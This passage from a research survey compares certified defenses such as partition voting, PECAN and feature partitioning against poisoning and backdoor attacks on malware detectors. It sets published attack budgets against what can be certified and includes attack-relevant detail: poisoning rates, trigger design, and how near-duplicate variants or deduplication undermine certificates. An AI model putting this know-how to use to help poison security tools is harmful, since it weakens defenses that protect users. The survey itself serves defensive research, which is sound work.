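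PECAN can certify some EMBER files against a one-feature trigger, and with either 200 or 400 partitions it did better than BagFlip at every poisoning rate tested. But those rates were tiny, and with 400 partitions even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 100 altered files, or 0.017% of the training set.

### Splitting the features instead of the files

In *feature partition aggregation*, every model is trained on all the training files, but each uses different features. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes the method as partition voting turned on its side. If the training set is a table with a row for each file and a column for each feature, this method divides the columns among the models, whereas ordinary partitioning divides the rows.

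A changed feature can then affect only one model, whether the attacker changes it in the training data, in the tested file or in both. The radius is again half the gap between the two labels' votes, but measured in features instead of files. A feature changed in both places counts once. The guarantee holds even if every training file is poisoned, as long as the number of changed features stays within the radius.

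Hammoudeh and Lowd motivate this method with a sensor network, where an attacker who controls one sensor can corrupt one column of the whole table. The method also fits a fixed trigger well, because the trigger occupies the same few columns in every file that contains it. Their tests covered four datasets, with a median certificate of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 photographs, 12 pixels on handwritten digits, 4 features on weather data and 3 features on house prices.

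The certificate does not cover added or removed training files. Its main version also assumes that the labels stay the same, though Hammoudeh and Lowd give further results for attackers who change them. So it gives no guarantee against an attacker who submits mislabelled copies of malware, and only an indirect one against an attacker who uploads new benign programs with a trigger. The guarantee is indirect because it compares the poisoned training set with one that has the same uploads without the trigger, although those files would not be there without the attacker.

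Triggers that vary from file to file are another weakness, because the certificate must cover every column that any of them uses. Three triggers of three features each can occupy nine columns. PECAN's certificate allows the attacker to choose different features for each file, so it needs a budget of only three features per file.

### How the defenses did on triggered malware

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on EMBER, using the explanation-guided backdoor with a three-feature trigger and 600 poisoned training files (0.1%). Partition voting and PECAN each used 3,000 partitions, and feature partitioning used 8. They left out BagFlip because it had done poorly on EMBER. The results are for malware that carries the trigger, and the attack succeeds when the system calls such a file benign without abstaining.

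| Defense | Attack succeeds | Malware caught | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | never |
| Partition voting | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% |
| One network trained for stability | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% |
| PECAN without the stability check, always answering | 25.47% | 74.53% | never |
| Feature partitioning | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% |

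The figures for PECAN without the stability check come from the third version of the paper, and the other rows come from the fourth. Both versions measure attack success the same way, but the third reports somewhat different results, including 24.87% for partition voting and 1.18% for PECAN. The undefended result is an average over five runs, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

PECAN mostly replaces wrong answers with abstentions, and it doesn't catch more of the triggered malware than the undefended network. If the operator blocks every file on which PECAN abstains, only the 2.19% of triggered malware that it certifies as benign gets through. But blocking them all is hardly practical, since PECAN also abstained on more than half of the ordinary test files. If the operator instead lets the files on which PECAN abstains run, 70.54% of the triggered malware gets through, slightly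 more than with no defense.

The version that always gives a verdict is more relevant to an operator who has to decide on every file. It missed about a quarter of the triggered malware, compared with two thirds for the undefended network. No proof guarantees that rate, and a different attack might get more malware past it.

The result for partition voting is also relevant to the disagreement about what its certificate covers. Partition voting abstains when a file's radius is too small for the budget. If the wrong verdicts it gave had radii large enough to cover all 600 altered files, then its theorem implies that an ensemble trained on clean data would also have called those triggered files benign. Those files would then violate the condition that the trigger fails without poison, unless the ensemble would have missed them even without the trigger.

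Smaller triggers show how much of the problem comes from the weak base classifiers:

| Features in the trigger | Attack succeeds, no defense | Attack succeeds, partition voting | Attack succeeds, PECAN | PECAN abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.75% | 25.15% | 3.82% | 46.74% |
| 2 | 44.26% | 33.87% | 3.38% | 61.34% |
| 3 | 67.16% | 33.91% | 2.19% | 68.35% |

With a one-feature trigger, partition voting missed more malware than no defense. A network trained on about 200 files probably misses much malware with or without a trigger, and voting can't correct mistakes that most of the networks share. The attacker's success rate against PECAN falls as the trigger grows, but only because more of PECAN's networks fail the stability check, so it abstains more often.

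Feature partitioning had the lowest attack success, partly because its certificate suits a fixed trigger. It also abstains often because, with eight models and ties counting as benign, a malicious verdict can withstand three changed features only if all eight models agree. When the attacker used three different triggers, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of models to 23 so that the certificate could cover nine features, which required at least 21 models to agree. Feature partitioning then abstained on 86.65% of the triggered malware and caught 13.07%, while PECAN abstained on 61.75% and caught 36.74%.

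### When one edit changes many features

All of these budgets count changed features, but a malware author changes features by editing a file. In the test above, the attack changed exactly three numbers in each vector, and a real program with only those changes might not exist.

Adding a writable section to a Windows program increases both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections, as Severi and colleagues point out. It can also change the file size, the section properties and the byte statistics, which fill several hundred positions in the EMBER vector. A certificate that covers changes to three features counts every changed feature equally, however small the change. Adding some meaningless data could therefore exceed that limit even if the detector's verdict hardly depends on the features that changed.

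Severi and colleagues faced the same problem from the attacker's side. Most EMBER features are hashed, so an attacker can't easily set one to a chosen value. Of the 35 features they could edit directly, 17 remained after they removed those that depended on one another. These limits make some triggers harder to build, but they don't help the certificate, which has to account for every changed feature, including those the attacker didn't mean to change.

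For EMBER's features, then, a three-feature certificate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do to a real program. It is more informative for the Android data, where each feature records whether an app has some property. The attack on that data used only permissions and hardware components, each of which can be added with one line in the app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs. The certificate's limit is therefore clear, at three added lines, but it is low, since the published trigger used 30.

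Companies could define the budget more usefully in feature partitioning by giving each model the features that tend to change together, such as the byte statistics or the imported functions. The proof limits the number of affected models, so it would still hold if one edit changed hundreds of features belonging to the same model. But an edit that affects the file's size, section table and bytes might reach three models out of eight, the most that a unanimous malicious vote can withstand.

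PECAN is more flexible because its radius formula doesn't involve features. It needs only a proof that a network's classification stays the same for every file the attacker could make. If a verifier could prove this for any data appended to the end of a program, for example, the same formula would give a certificate against that edit. The hard parts are writing such a verifier and getting enough networks to pass.

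A third possibility is to measure the size of the changes instead of counting them, so that many tiny side effects still amount to a small change. This requires a sensible common scale for the features. Hammoudeh and Lowd prefer counting for tabular data because its features have different types and scales, and EMBER's features range from fractions of bytes to whole file sizes.

### Certificates from noise, privacy and training bounds

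*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) makes it easier to prove guarantees for budgets of this last kind. It sets separate limits on the number of altered training samples, the change to each sample's features, the change to its label, and the change to the tested file. It supports several distance measures for feature changes, including ones that depend on the size of the change.

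Like BagFlip, the method draws random subsamples, adds noise to the training data and the tested file, and takes a vote. The proof uses an *f-divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far the attacker's changes can shift the distribution of noisy inputs. The verdict is guaranteed to hold if the winning label is far enough ahead that no shift within this bound could overturn the vote.

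This proof calculates a limit for each component and combines the limits, whereas earlier proofs needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attack. It groups the possible subsamples by how many altered files they contain, finds a limit for each group, and weights it by the group's probability. Several earlier certificates, including the one for bagging, are special cases. The new results cover poisoning measured by general distances when bagging is combined with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise. But the guarantee assumes the attacker only alters samples and does not insert or delete them, so, like BagFlip's, it does not cover a newly uploaded file.

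Certificates based on *differential privacy* add randomness to the training algorithm itself. Training is ε-differentially private if changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε. Changing *r* samples then multiplies it by at most *e*^(*r*ε). Suppose models trained this way call a file malicious 99% of the time. The attacker can raise the 1% chance of a benign verdict to at most 1% × *e*^(*r*ε), which stays below one half as long as

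*r* < ln(50)/ε ≈ 3.9/ε.

At ε = 1, this covers three altered files. Covering 600 would require lowering ε to about 0.0065, which would add so much randomness that the models would probably learn very little. In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues called the privacy-based certificates of the time ineffective and noted that they don't cover triggers.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Saxena et al., 2026) improves the calculation by describing an algorithm's privacy in more detail than a single ε can. This makes it practical to analyse the usual private training method for neural networks, which adds noise at every step. The simple formula above can greatly understate this method's guarantee because it assumes the worst case for each changed sample separately.

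The same survey of earlier work describes a method by Sosnin and colleagues (2025) that bounds the training process without adding noise. It extends the approach of the tree proofs to models trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps that each depend on the training data. If some of the data may be poisoned, each step has a range of possible results, and so do the final parameters. A verdict is certified if every model in that final range produces it. This could certify a single network without dividing the data among thousands of weaker ones, but the ranges tend to widen at every step.

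Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead use the mathematics of very wide neural networks, which also underlies the exact certificates against label flips. Their certificates for graph neural networks and support vector machines cover poisoning, backdoors and flipped labels.

There is less evidence on malware. Zhang and colleagues mention XRand, an earlier privacy-based defense designed against the explanation-guided attack, but it assumes a different kind of attacker and its guarantee is probabilistic. The abstract of the f-divergence paper doesn't mention malware. It is unclear how large a budget any of the newer methods could certify on a dataset like EMBER.

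## Poisoning rates reported for malware, set against what can be certified

A certificate helps against an attack only if its radius is at least as large as the change the attacker makes to the training set. Published attacks on malware detectors use between five and several thousand poisoned files, mainly because the attacks have different goals.

### How many files the attacks used

A malware author usually has no reason to protect anyone else's malware, so *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a backdoor trigger that works mainly on one chosen family of Android malware. The researchers used two thirds of a collection of 149,534 apps for training and poisoned 0.1% of that training set, or about 100 apps. Counting only malware that a clean detector had caught, the poisoned detector missed 74% to 98% of the chosen family's malware carrying the trigger, across ten families,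 and 9% to 66% of other malware carrying it. Performance on clean files barely changed.

Those results come from edits to feature vectors, but the attack also worked when the trigger was built into real apps. When the trigger was designed using only a tenth of the training data, success rates on three of the families ranged from 49% to 95%.

The table compares this attack with others. Bi-Iocane is Yang and colleagues' attack on antivirus labels, and its budget is for one target.

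| Attack and goal | Training set | Poisoned files | Poisoning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues: get one benign Android app flagged | 32,900 | 5 | 0.015% | Worked in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model |
| Bi-Iocane: change the verdict on a chosen Windows file | 169,000 | 100 | 0.06% | 92.08% of targets misclassified |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*: hide one Android malware family | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 74% to 98% of the triggered family missed |
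| Zhang and colleagues' test of a Windows backdoor | 600,000 | 600 | 0.1% | 67.16% of triggered malware missed |
| Severi and colleagues: hide any triggered Windows malware | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | Over 97% of triggered malware missed |
| Lan and colleagues: make an Android detector worse overall | 32,900 | 328 to 3,287 | 1% to 10% | 8 to 12 percentage points less malware caught |

The budget depends heavily on how much the attacker wants to change. Changing the verdict on one app took five files, but it took 3,287 to lower the share of malware that boosted trees caught from 85.2% to 76.8%. A neural network was more fragile and lost 11.6 points with 328. (Both of these results are at a 0.1% false-positive rate.)

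The five-file result is close to a best case for the attacker. It applies to a single target, the TikTok app, and to detectors that allow 1% false positives. At 0.1%, it took 50 planted files to make boosted trees flag the app in half of the runs, and a linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000.

Lan and colleagues also list fifteen earlier poisoning attacks on malware detectors. Ten target particular files or kinds of malware, including a 2022 Android backdoor by Li and co-authors that changes both labels and features. The list compares the attacks by goal, attacker knowledge and what the attacker changes, but not by poisoning budget.

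The poisoning rate alone doesn't determine how strong an attack is. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) points out that, even with the trigger's features fixed, the values chosen for them can strongly affect the attack's success and how easily filters detect it. Percentages can also hide how small many research datasets are. *RAMP* (2026) tests a backdoor on a collection of 40,000 Windows programs, where a 1% rate would mean at most 400 files, compared with 6,000 in EMBER.

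The attacks on single files are the simplest to certify against. They add new files to the training set and do not modify the target file, so an ordinary voting certificate covers them, counting each added file as one change to the training set. Against the backdoor attacks, the certificate covers only the poisoned training files, not the trigger added to the file being classified.

### From an upload to a training set

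All these budgets are counts of files already in the training set. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many uploads an attacker would need to get them there.

Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 modified benign apps to VirusTotal and later had them deleted, but they only simulated the poisoning of the detectors. An average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each app, and every app had some detections. Yang and colleagues likewise assume that companies collect the planted files. They acknowledge that a real pipeline might stop some of them by checking where files came from, removing duplicates, scanning again later or having staff review them.

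The VirusTotal incident that AVID recorded, with its many variants of one ransomware file, is evidence that people submit files in bulk, but not of how many variants any company trained on. If a company keeps one in ten of the files it receives, an attacker would need to upload about 1,000 files to plant 100.

Whether a modified file gets the wrong label also depends on the labelling rule. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 modified benign programs and 30 modified malicious ones to VirusTotal. The average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9 for the benign programs and fell from 52.4 to 29.4 for the malware. A company that labels files malicious from about 10 detections would mislabel the typical benign program but still label the typical malware correctly. EMBER's stricter rule, with cutoffs of zero detections for benign files and 40 for malicious ones, would exclude both.

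*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* separates the number of planted samples from the share of them that end up mislabelled. If that share is zero, the planted malware amounts to extra training against evasion. If it is 30%, 100 planted samples include 30 mislabelled ones. A voting certificate must still count all 100, because the proof ignores labels and assumes that any inserted file can change a model's vote.

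The same experiment removes existing samples as it adds planted ones, to keep the two classes balanced. Each removal also increases the required radius by one, so a company that balanced its training set this way might need a radius of 200 to cover 100 planted files.

### The Bi-Iocane experiment

Yang and colleagues tested their attack on 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious. They used 70% (about 169,000 files) for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained eight detectors, some on features like EMBER's and others on raw bytes, instruction sequences, graphs of program structure, or images made from a program's bytes.

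Thirteen antivirus engines supplied the labels for the planted files. A file was labelled malicious if any engine flagged it and benign otherwise. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that every detector classified correctly before the attack. For each target, the researchers added between 5 and 100 mislabelled files to the training set, then tested the unmodified program. Attack success is the share of the 60 targets that the retrained detector misclassified, averaged over the eight detectors.

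| Poisoned files per target | Share of the training set | Poisoned files for all 60 targets | Share of the training set | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 300 | 0.18% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 600 | 0.35% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 1,500 | 0.88% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 1.7% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 6,000 | 3.4% | 92.08% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the file counts. Some of the paper's own figures are slightly higher, such as 3.711% for the largest budget.

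The 0.06% rate describes the poison for one target, but the detectors that produced the 92.08% success rate had trained on the poison for all 60 targets at once. Some of the success might come from the combined effect, though separate tests on two single targets suggest that most of it doesn't. With 100 planted files and no other poison, all eight detectors misclassified a sample of the WannaCry ransomware, and all eight misclassified a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With five planted files, four detectors misclassified the WannaCry sample and six misclassified the Kaspersky component. Two programs are a small sample, but these tests are the paper's clearest evidence about an attacker who targets one file.

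With five poison files per target, the EMBER-style detector misclassified 76.67% of the targets, while one of the image-based networks misclassified only 23.33%. With 100 per target, every detector misclassified more than 86%. The attack would have been hard to notice from overall performance, because the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43% without poison and never fell by more than 0.15 points.

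The success rates also assume that every planted file gets the wrong label. When tested against one engine at a time, the manipulation changed the label of 91% of the malware and 86% of the benign files on average, but the benign figure covers only the ten engines where the researchers found a method that worked. An attacker would therefore have to discard the files that kept their correct label, which is easy for anyone who can scan files before submitting them.

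### The test against partition aggregation

The study tested six defenses, including deep partition aggregation with five partitions, which reduced average attack success from 92.08% to 86.38%. (The paper's results for the eight detectors average 86.58%, so one of the printed numbers may be wrong.) Against one of the detectors that read raw bytes, attack success rose from 86.67% to 95%.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing in this setup, although the result looks bad for a certified defense. With *k* = 5, even a unanimous vote has a radius of only ⌊5/2⌋ = 2, so the verdict is safe against two inserted files. The training set contained 6,000 inserted files, including 100 for each target.

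Splitting the training set into five partitions does not lower the poisoning rate. A hash function spreads the 100 files for one target about evenly, so each model gets around 20 of them along with about 34,000 clean files. The rate in each partition is still 0.06%, and all five models learn the same error about the target program. By contrast, the random label flips that Anisetti and colleagues spread over 21 random forests probably led the forests to make different mistakes.

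It is also unclear whether 86.38% measures the vote. Yang and colleagues say they averaged attack success over five subsets. One vote on each of 60 targets would give a success rate that is a multiple of 1/60, but the 84% reported for the EMBER-style detector is not. It is a multiple of 1/300, which fits an average of five separate success rates.

If those rates are for the five models individually, the attack could succeed more or less often against their combined vote. Suppose each model misclassified 86.6% of the targets and the errors were independent. At least three of the five would then be wrong on about 98% of the targets, so voting would help the attacker. If all five models failed on the same targets, the vote would also fail on 86.6% of the targets.

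A proper test of the certificate would need many more partitions. If all the models agreed, certifying a verdict against 100 inserted files would take at least 200 partitions for a benign verdict and 201 for a malicious one, because ties count as benign. Each partition would then hold about 840 files. If only nine in ten models agreed, the ensemble would need about 250 partitions of about 675 files each.

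In this experiment, a radius of 100 would prove only that the verdict on one target stays the same whether or not the training set includes the 100 files planted for that target. The other 5,900 planted files would be present in both cases. To guarantee the same verdict as training on entirely clean data, the certificate would have to cover all 6,000 planted files. That would take at least 12,000 partitions of about 15 files each, which is probably too few files for a malware detector to learn much from.

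### What each poisoning rate requires

Partition voting can certify an insertion rate of at most 1/(2*s*), where *s* is the average number of files in a partition. To certify a given rate *r*, a company can therefore use partitions that average at most 1/(2*r*) files. It needs at least twice as many partitions as inserted files, plus one more if the verdict is malicious.

The next table uses training sets of 170,000 files (about the size in the Bi-Iocane experiment), 600,000 files (as in EMBER) and 20 million files (roughly the scale of the public SOREL-20M collection). Each of the last three columns gives the number of inserted files, followed by the minimum *k*.

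| Poisoning rate | Largest *s*, all models agree | Largest *s*, nine in ten agree | 170,000 files | 600,000 files | 20 million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 17; 34 | 60; 120 | 2,000; 4,000 |
| 0.06% | 833 | 667 | 102; 204 | 360; 720 | 12,000; 24,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 400 | 170; 340 | 600; 1,200 | 20,000; 40,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 | 1,700; 3,400 | 6,000; 12,000 | 200,000; 400,000 |

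For altered files, *k* doubles and *s* halves. The minimum *k* assumes that all the models agree, so a working system would need more.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, each model can learn from thousands of files, which may well be enough for a useful detector. At 1%, the rate of the best-known Windows backdoor, each model can learn from at most 50. A decision tree with 31 leaves, like those in the original EMBER model, would then have fewer than two training files per leaf.

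Prediction also takes more compute further down the table. A company with 20 million files that wanted to certify against a poisoning rate of 0.1% would have to run at least 40,000 models on every file it scans.

### A fixed number of files, or a fixed share

Whether more data helps the defender depends on what limits the attacker. The next table compares an attacker who can plant 100 files with one who can plant 0.06% of the training set. The partition sizes again assume a unanimous vote.

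| Training set | Share that 100 files make up | Largest *s* against 100 files | Files that 0.06% makes up | Largest *s* against 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0.059% | 850 | 102 | 833 |
| 600,000 | 0.017% | 3,000 | 360 | 833 |
| 20 million | 0.0005% | 100,000 | 12,000 | 833 |

To certify against 100 poisoned files, the company needs about 200 partitions however much data it has, so all additional data improves each model. With 20 million files, each model could learn from 100,000, and certification might reduce accuracy only slightly. If the attacker can instead poison a fixed share of the data, the number of partitions has to grow with the dataset, so additional data only adds more models of the same quality.

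In a training set of 100 million files, within the range Severi and colleagues give for commercial detectors, a poisoning rate of 0.06% means 60,000 planted files, while 100 planted files are one in a million. A company with that much data could therefore certify its verdicts fairly easily if the campaigns it faces are small.

There is some evidence that an attacker who wants to damage a detector in general has to poison more files as the training set grows. Lan and colleagues ran the same attack at a 1% rate on two scales, with 8 spoofed apps in a training set of 800 and 328 in one of 32,900. The smaller attack lowered the share of malware caught by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, and the larger one by 1 to 12 points. The larger attack used about forty times as many files but did somewhat less damage, although the results varied a lot between runs.

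Targeted attacks could be different. Severi and colleagues explain poisoning as creating a dense patch of poisoned samples, which works best where genuine samples are sparse. By that reasoning, the number of genuine files that resemble the target should matter more than the size of the whole training set. If most of the files a company adds are unrelated programs, 100 planted files could still be enough to fool an undefended detector, however large the collection grows.

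If the number of planted files an attack needs does not grow with the training set, a large company's undefended detector would be surprisingly easy to attack, and partition voting would be most valuable where there is the most data. A direct test would keep the number of planted files constant and enlarge the training set. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran this test for their targeted attacks.

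### The radii reached on EMBER

The ceilings above assume that the models agree, but real models often don't. The best evidence on how much they agree comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments on EMBER. The last column gives the share of test files without a trigger that each system classified correctly with a certificate for the stated budget.

| Defense | Training files per model | Budget covered | Correct and certified |
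|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, 3,000 models | 200 | 600 altered files | 79.06% |
| Bagging, 1,000 models | 300 | 600 altered files | 72.94% |
| PECAN, 3,000 models | 200 | 600 altered files and three features of the tested file | 42.44% |

With partition voting, a radius of 1,200 covers up to 600 altered files or 1,200 inserted ones. Those 1,200 insertions are 0.2% of the training set, which is twelve times the largest budget Bi-Iocane used for one target and more than three times the 360 files that the same 0.06% rate would mean on EMBER. For most files, then, partition voting can already certify verdicts against the smallest budgets reported for attacks on single files.

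Partition voting is less accurate than an undefended network, which classified 98.37% of the same test files correctly. It abstained on only 5.20% of the files, but another 15.74% received a wrong verdict with a radius of at least 1,200, so an attacker doesn't need any poison to get those files misclassified.

A company worried about attacks that poison around 100 files could use a few hundred partitions instead of 3,000. Each would hold well over a thousand EMBER files, so the models would probably be more accurate. Published malware experiments have concentrated on larger attacks or on triggers, so there is little evidence on how much accuracy this would recover.

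Backdoors are even harder to certify against at the reported poisoning rates. With the 400 partitions that Zhang and colleagues used in their main comparison on EMBER, PECAN can cover at most 100 altered files (0.017%), a sixth of the rate in *Jigsaw Puzzle* and a sixtieth of the 1% used by Severi and colleagues. Using 3,000 partitions raises the limit to about 750 altered files or 1,500 inserted ones. This still does not cover the weaker version of Severi and colleagues' attack, which uses 1,500 poisoned files, because even if all of them were new uploads, a unanimous malicious verdict has a radius of only 1,499.

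Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PECAN's radii on EMBER are small and suggest combining PECAN with filters. The certificate would rule out attacks with very few poisoned files, which filters tend to miss, and force attackers to use more files, which would be easier to detect. Their test supports the claim that filters tend to miss small attacks, since most of the filters they tried barely weakened a backdoor with 600 poisoned files.

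*Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that MNTD detected the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' backdoor. MNTD trains thousands of small clean and poisoned models and learns to tell them apart. It ranked a poisoned EMBER model as more suspicious than a clean one about 92% of the time. But the poisoning rate in that test was 4%, probably 12,000 files or more. At a 1% poisoning rate, an isolation forest missed nearly all the poisoned files when the trigger imitated common benign software. An attacker who poisons between about 0.25% and 1% of the training set could therefore exceed what 3,000 partitions can certify and still get past some filters.

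## Near-duplicate files, rare families and repeated retraining

A certificate counts poisoned files, which is a fair measure of an attacker's effort only if each file takes effort to make. Malware authors can produce thousands of slight variants of one program with almost no effort, as somebody did in the VirusTotal incident that AVID recorded. Genuine files are also unevenly distributed, with tens of thousands of samples from each of a few malware families and only a handful from each of thousands of others. The archive also keeps growing, so files poisoned last year may still be in it when the company retrains.

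### What variants do to the vote

The proof behind partition voting still holds when the training data contains near-duplicates, because it already assumes that every poisoned file reaches a different partition. An ordinary hash assigns variants to partitions as if they were unrelated files, so variants make that worst case easy to reach.

A hash function that outsiders can't predict helps a little. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes one that multiplies each input value by a randomly chosen weight and takes the sum modulo a large prime. If the weights stay secret, an attacker can't easily aim a file at a particular partition. But an attacker with many variants hardly needs to aim. By calculation, files that land at random reach half of 3,000 partitions after about 2,080 insertions, compared with 1,500 for perfectly aimed files.

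The same study measured attacks far beyond the certified budget, using 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. A backdoor with a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images (0.1%) succeeded 67% of the time against a single network but only 0.35% of the time against 16 partitions. Against three partitions, 3,843 poisoned images, or about 1,281 per network, succeeded 75% of the time. For this faint trigger, the number of poisoned samples per model therefore seems to matter more than their share, which favors an attacker who can easily produce many variants. With a large, obvious trigger, partitioning helped only against the smallest attacks. Using 16 partitions instead of a single network cut the success rate of 32 poisoned images from 70% to 23%, but that of 384 poisoned images only from 98% to 97%.

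### Counting groups instead of files

A company can make variants less useful to an attacker by hashing a *group key*, a value that similar files share, instead of the whole file. In the ransomware incident, all the variants had the same compile time, so a key made from it would have put them all into one partition, where they could have changed only one vote.

The certified radius is then the maximum number of distinct keys allowed among the inserted and deleted files. If 2,100 of 3,000 models classify a file as benign, the radius is 600, which covers any number of inserted files with at most 600 distinct keys among them. It still covers any 600 files, because they can't have more than 600 keys.

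Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, prove a general version of the partition theorem that shows which keys are allowed. They divide the data into objects known to be clean and objects that may be poisoned. A possibly poisoned object's partition may depend on that object and on the clean ones, but not on any other possibly poisoned object. If one poisoned object can change several partitions, the certified budget is divided by the number of partitions it can change. They tested the theorem on graphs, and its application to malware keys follows from the mathematics rather than from an experiment.

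How well a key protects depends on how hard it is for an attacker to change. The compile time is a field in the file, so an attacker could give every variant a different one, and the radius would be back to 600 files. A key based on the program's code would be harder to vary, but it might also group unrelated programs that share a library.

Broad groups also make the detector less accurate. If files were grouped by malware family, each family would fall into one partition, and only one of the 3,000 models would train on it. In *EMBER2024*, 12 families have more than 10,000 files each and together make up 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets. Almost every model would therefore train without samples of the most common malware.

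### Clustering and deduplication

A similarity measure alone does not provide a group key, because file A may resemble file B, and B may resemble C, without A resembling C. A company could form groups by clustering the whole collection, but then a file's group would depend on which other files are present. One planted file that resembles two groups might merge them and move all their members to a new partition. The certificate fails unless the company can prove a limit on how many partitions one file can affect.

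The theorem allows for clean objects, which suggests a safer design. The company could cluster only files its own staff have vetted, freeze the groups, and assign each new file to the nearest group.

Deduplication violates the condition in the same way. EMBER2024 filled each week's quota by drawing files at random and dropping any that a similarity measure placed too close to a file already chosen that week. A planted file drawn early could therefore exclude genuine files that resemble it, and other files would take their places. Each removal and replacement could affect a different partition.

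In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on a different guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much one training sample can influence a model. They made 256 images that each counted as a duplicate of one CIFAR-10 photograph but not of one another. Because of deduplication, adding or removing the original photograph changed 256 samples in the final training set. The training method guaranteed a privacy loss of at most ε = 1, but the loss for the whole system was at least 7.5. With a guaranteed limit of 3, it was at least 22.

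The certificate from partition voting would fail for the same reason. If one inserted file caused the removal of 256 files spread at random across 3,000 partitions, the expected number of changed partitions would be about 245, but the certificate would count only one insertion. To exploit this, an attacker would need a file that resembles many genuine files that don't resemble one another. The photograph experiment doesn't show how easy it would be to build such an executable.

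Leaving all the duplicates in isn't a good solution either. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) points out that near-duplicates can have a large combined effect even when a guarantee limits the effect of each one.

The solution is to divide the files into partitions first and remove duplicates within each one. A planted file can then cause the removal only of files in its own partition. If an ordinary hash assigned the files, this would remove few variants, because they would be scattered across partitions, but a group key would put them in the same one. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining their certificate with filters for poisoned files. The certificate would remain valid if the filter ran separately in each partition, but not if it compared each file with the whole collection.

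### Families with few samples

Partitioning is hardest on rare malware. Suppose a family has 300 files in EMBER's 600,000-file training set, and an ordinary hash spreads them over 3,000 partitions. The chance that a given partition gets none of them is

(1 − 1/3,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 90.5%.

On average, 2,714 models train on no files from the family, 272 train on one, and 14 train on two or more. Bagging with random subsamples of 200 files gives almost the same odds.

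The other models may still detect the family if it resembles more common malware. In the worst case, every model that wasn't trained on the family classifies it as benign. The next table assumes this worst case, and that training on a single sample is enough for a model to detect the family. The numbers are calculated averages, not measurements.

| Partitions | Files in each | Models that have seen the family | Verdict on a new member | Certified radius |
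|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 200 | 286 | Benign (wrong) | 1,214 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 190 | Malicious | 39 |
| 180 | 3,333 | 146 | Malicious | 55 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 95 | Malicious | 44 |

With 3,000 partitions, the ensemble fails to detect the family and certifies that wrong prediction against 1,214 inserted files. About 180 partitions work best for a family of this size, but the certified radius is still less than a fifth of the number of files in it. That proportion is roughly the same for families of other sizes, so the ensemble could hardly certify a family of five files against one insertion.

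Most families are small. EMBER2024 has 6,787 identified families, of which 3,124 have five files or fewer. With 3,000 partitions, a family needs about 2,080 files before half the models have trained on at least one of them.

Gosch and colleagues measured a similar problem on Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset with seven classes. Dividing it into 281 partitions left an average of four labelled examples in each. With 80 partitions, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for an undivided model. They recovered much of the loss by letting each model label more examples itself. That method relies on unlabelled examples whose features the attacker can't change, but a malware company gets its unlabelled files from outsiders.

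### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A better defense might not solve the problem. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that the amount of poison any defense can tolerate depends on how much clean data the task requires.

Suppose the full training set has *N* samples, and *n* is the smallest number of clean training samples from which some learner can classify a given test file correctly with a chosen high probability. The conjecture is that an attacker can make any learner do no better than guessing on that file by changing an average of *N*/*n* samples, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples. The reasoning is that if one in every *n* samples is poisoned, a learner that needs *n* samples can be expected to receive at least one poisoned sample.

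The limit varies between test files because some are harder to learn than others. In the example above, one file in 2,000 belongs to the rare family. If a model must be trained on a member to recognize the family, *n* is about 2,000 and *N*/*n* is about 300, the same as the number of genuine members. For a family of five files, the limit is about five. For malware that a model can recognize after training on any 200 files, the limit is about 3,000. These estimates ignore the constant factor, but they suggest that the same detector could be robust on common malware and fragile on rare malware.

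Wang and colleagues prove the relationship for three simplified problems. The closest to the case of a rare family is *instance memorization*, in which the inputs have nothing in common, so a learner can only memorize each one's label. If there are *m* equally common inputs, learning the label of one takes on the order of *m* samples, and an attacker can corrupt it by changing about *N*/*m* of the *N* training samples.

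The general claim remains unproven. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this approach may overestimate the damage from attacks aimed at many predictions at once, because the same poison may not work on every test sample. That objection matters less when a malware author wants to get one program past the detector.

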